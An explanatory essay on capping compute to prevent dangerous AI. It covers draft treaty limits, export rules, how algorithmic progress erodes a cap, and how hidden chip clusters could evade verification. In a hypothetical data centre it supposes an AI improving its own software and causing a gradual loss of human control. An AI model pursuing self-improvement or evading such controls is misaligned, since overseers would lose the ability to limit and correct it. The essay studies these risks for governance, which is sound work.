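Physical limits allow machines to make the Earth too hot for people, but people can set stricter limits. They can try to cap compute below the amount a dangerous AI needs. Nobody knows that amount, so they have to guess, and it falls as software improves.

### What a cap can restrict

A cap on training compute limits the total number of operations used to train a model. A low enough cap prevents anyone from building a dangerous model. But it doesn't restrict the use of models that already exist, including how many copies people run or how long each copy works on a problem.

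A cap on running compute limits how much compute a model may use once it is in service, and therefore how many copies can run and how fast. It would help most against harms that take a great deal of thinking and least against those that a few minds can cause, such as NotPetya.

Electricity is the easiest thing to cap, because a meter shows how much a building draws. A cap would limit both training and running AI. But as chips improve, they do more computation with the same electricity, and a meter doesn't show whether a building is training a new AI or forecasting the weather.

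A government could also limit the number of chips in one place. This would mainly obstruct training, which needs fast connections between chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that running a model is much easier to spread over many sites than training one. Someone might also find a way to train across many small sites with slow connections.

### A treaty against large training runs

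People have been proposing caps on compute for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described a "Compute Pause Button", which would block training above a critical level through licences, export controls or controls built into chips.

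The most detailed proposal comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft treaty with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
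| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Other training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Only at declared sites, under monitoring |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting computing instead, with a margin for error.

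The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters of chips and move them to declared sites. Members would use export controls and sanctions against anyone who built a superintelligence anyway, and could go further to disrupt the project if those failed.

The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. The draft describes restricting research as normally a bad idea, but necessary for a limit on computing to last.

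### Legal thresholds that forbid nothing

Existing laws use similar numbers to pick out the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone. They don't limit how large a model a company can train if it meets their requirements. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models above it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

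An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to being a cap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s by the conversion in the draft treaty.

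The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting the work between them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when someone else uses remote computing to train a model for such a company. But officials decide on licences case by case, and American companies face no limit.

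The rule also caps how much computing power a customer can use at once, not the total over time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same speed per chip, 758 would take just over two weeks. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the American limit and still train a model that the treaty would forbid.

### How better software wears a cap away

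Suppose that training a dangerous model takes D operations today and that the law allows only D/M, so the cap is a factor M below the dangerous level. If better software divides the requirement by g every year, the requirement after t years is D/g^t. It falls to the level of the cap when g^t = M, which happens after

t = ln M / ln g years.

With M = 100, the cap lasts about 11 years if g is 1.5, 4.2 years if g is 3, and 2 years if g is 10.

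If software efficiency triples each year (g = 3), making the cap ten times lower adds only 2.1 years of protection. Slowing software progress helps much more, which is why the draft treaty restricts research. The treaty is meant to allow a halt that could last for decades, but a margin of 100 lasts 20 years only if efficiency improves by less than 26% a year.

The limits were chosen for the algorithms of mid-2025. By December 2026, about 16 months later, they would have to be four times lower to give the same protection if g is 3, or more than 20 times lower if g is 10.

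### Estimates of how fast software improves

The usual method is to compare how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, with factors from 1 to 50 for different families of models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from an older study.

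In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10, and he gives an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He acknowledges that the data are poor. Companies often don't publish how much computing they used, and one published correction suggests that an estimate in his earlier work could be up to nine times too high.

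Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has produced some of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a weighted average of the trends gives 60× per year, though Epoch AI reports his overall guess as 20×. The draft treaty uses 3×.

Estimates for running a model are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the falling prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware and found an improvement of about threefold a year. Tadepalli pooled an estimate of this kind with three estimates for training and got 2.5-fold a year.

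| Source | Estimate of g, with range | How long a margin of 100 would last |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 5 years (2.3 to 11) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 years (1.2 to forever) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

The highest figures describe how fast models trained with less compute catch up with those trained with more, and it isn't clear that they apply to a cap. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress at the frontier came mainly from more training compute, while better techniques made the most difference to models below it. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a large one's answers. In one early case described by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97% of the large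 one's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

That shortcut works only if the large model already exists. If a worldwide cap takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous model, there is nothing dangerous to copy, and the catch-up figures probably exaggerate how fast the cap would lose its effect. If someone has already built one, the figures may be about right.

### Whether software progress needs big computers

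A cap might also slow software improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. They removed well-known improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects.

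Even after adding other improvements from published work, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year over 11 years.

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the rest came from the interaction between better designs and bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design called the LSTM by a wider margin as training runs grew. It needed about 1/8 as much computing to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computers of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

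If future progress works the same way, developers under a cap would miss many of the gains and might not discover the ideas behind them. Ho notes that some recent ideas, such as training models to reason at length, would probably have done little for the small models of a few years ago. Researchers who could run only small experiments might have abandoned those ideas.

This is encouraging for supporters of caps, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP each, and the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. They also leave out most of what developers do after the initial training. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress, since models kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew.

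The limit of 10^24 FLOP is above the scale at which the transformer's advantage is already enormous, so developers under the treaty would keep that advantage. They would lose only the benefit of inventions that become useful above the limit. A cap probably reduces g, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Spending more when a model runs

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model work longer on each problem. Ord gives a rule of thumb for this:

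effective orders of magnitude = those spent on training + 0.7 × the extra ones spent on running.

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual compute per task performs like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need to raise compute per task by a factor of 10^(2/0.7), or about 700, to cancel out a training cap with M = 100.

Using more compute to run each copy of a model reduces the number of copies that can run at once. Chips that could run 700,000 copies would run only 1,000 at the higher setting. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments a chance to study them before they spread. Extra running compute helps much more with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than with other problems. Many methods of using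 it stop helping beyond a certain point, though laboratories have been raising that point quickly.

Adding running compute to a legal threshold would be awkward because regulators can register a model once, but how much compute it uses depends on the user and the task. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own. Scher's team agrees that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which is why the team wants to stop early.

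### What a 20-watt brain shows

The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts by the usual estimate, and on 10 or 12 by lower ones. A cap on power would therefore have to be below 20 watts before physics alone ruled out a human-level mind.

The draft treaty's limits look high by this standard. Davidson and colleagues suppose that a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime, which is also the treaty's limit for training one model. Sixteen H100s have a peak rate of about 16 brain-equivalents. A machine that learned as efficiently as a brain could reach human level without exceeding the training limit or using a declared site.

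However, the brain is very weak evidence about when anyone will build such a machine. Nobody knows how it learns so much from so little experience. It evolved over hundreds of millions of years, which the lifetime figure leaves out. Birds proved that flight was possible, but people watched them for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, with an engine of about 12 horsepower. No person flew a figure of eight on muscle power alone until 1977.

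The first human-level AI may use far more power than a human brain, in which case a cap well above the brain's 20 watts could prevent it for a while. Engineers might take two years or a century to match the brain's efficiency. The brain is a reason to doubt that any fixed cap will work forever, but it isn't evidence that a particular cap will fail soon.

### Finding the chips

A cap can protect people only if someone can check that it is obeyed. Chips are easier to track than ideas because very few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

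They would also have to find the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 1,000 H100s use as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which is hard to notice among the factories of a large country.

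This gap is serious because even a small cluster can break the limit quickly. At the speed assumed in the treaty, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. Inspectors could miss violations of that size. They would be more likely to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take 1,000 chips more than three years. So verification works much better if the dangerous level is far above the legal limit.

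The gap widens as software improves. After two and a half years at g = 3, a single H100 (about $31,000 at 2025 prices) could do what takes 16 today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to start by watching a large share of the world's computing or keep adding to what they watch. Eventually they would have to watch home computers. Scher's team doubts this is possible and thinks it would be wrong anyway.

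At declared sites, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still letting the chips run models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the calculations an owner reported. Checks built into the chips might eventually replace visits, but secure versions are two to five years away, according to the draft.

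The ban on research is even harder to verify. The treaty proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and says that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. But AI systems now do part of it. Chen and colleagues cite a report that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. Someone could use a legal model for forbidden research in a declared data centre, and inspectors would have to read the model's work to find out. The proposal said in August 2025 that existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgment is now out of date.

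### What a cap is worth

A cap can slow development even if some developers evade it. Hiding chips is slow and expensive, and a developer with 1,000 secret chips would progress more slowly than one with a million in the open. A limit on the compute used to run a system reduces the number of copies that could act together. Keeping chips at declared sites gives inspectors fewer places to watch and makes the machines easier to turn off.

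A cap would also have large drawbacks. People would lose whatever better AI might have done for them, including in medicine. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, that investors would lose money, and that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. It argues that the present course is worse because it might leave ten people or fewer in control of a superintelligence.

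They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these measures, and it is hard to disagree if the chance is that high and the treaty would remove most of it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the treaty. A cap that lasts only four years does little good unless somebody uses those years to reduce the danger.

Neither the United States nor China was willing to accept such a treaty when it was written. The proposal is therefore to build up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

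### A cap on the one-gigawatt data centre

Suppose a government thinks the AI in the data centre would be dangerous with the full gigawatt, and cuts the centre's power supply to 10 megawatts. M is then 100. By the earlier estimate for H100s, the data centre could run up to 8,000 brain-equivalents instead of 800,000.

If the AI's software becomes three times more efficient each year, then after 4.2 years it will be able to do with 10 megawatts what now takes a gigawatt. If the owner could also install better chips, the cap would fail sooner. Computing per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If computing per joule improved at the same rate, the cap would last 3.4 years.

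The cut might slow the AI's work on its own software, because the AI could run fewer copies of itself and only smaller experiments. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude in total, and the cut offsets only two of them. To keep the ceiling below the threshold permanently, the government would have to lower the limit repeatedly or stop the AI from improving itself.

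A ten-megawatt cap would still allow 25,000 times the 400 watts estimated for NotPetya's alleged developers, so it wouldn't prevent large-scale digital destruction. It would do more to prevent a gradual loss of control, because the AI could advise far fewer institutions at once and people could check more of what it told them.

The government should also take the unused chips away. If they stay in the building, anyone who restores the power can undo the cap in minutes.

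Signs that a cap is failing would include:

- New models match older ones with much less computing, and the gap grows faster than regulators assumed.
- Extra running compute keeps improving results past the point where it used to stop helping.
- Many training runs end just below the limit, or one model goes through a series of runs that each stay below it.
- Factories have sold more chips than inspectors can find.
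- Small clusters multiply, with fast connections between them.
- Models show traces of training methods that the inspectors haven't approved.
- Exemptions become routine, or nobody lowers the limit as software improves.
- The AI in the data centre gets more done each month while its electricity meter shows no change.
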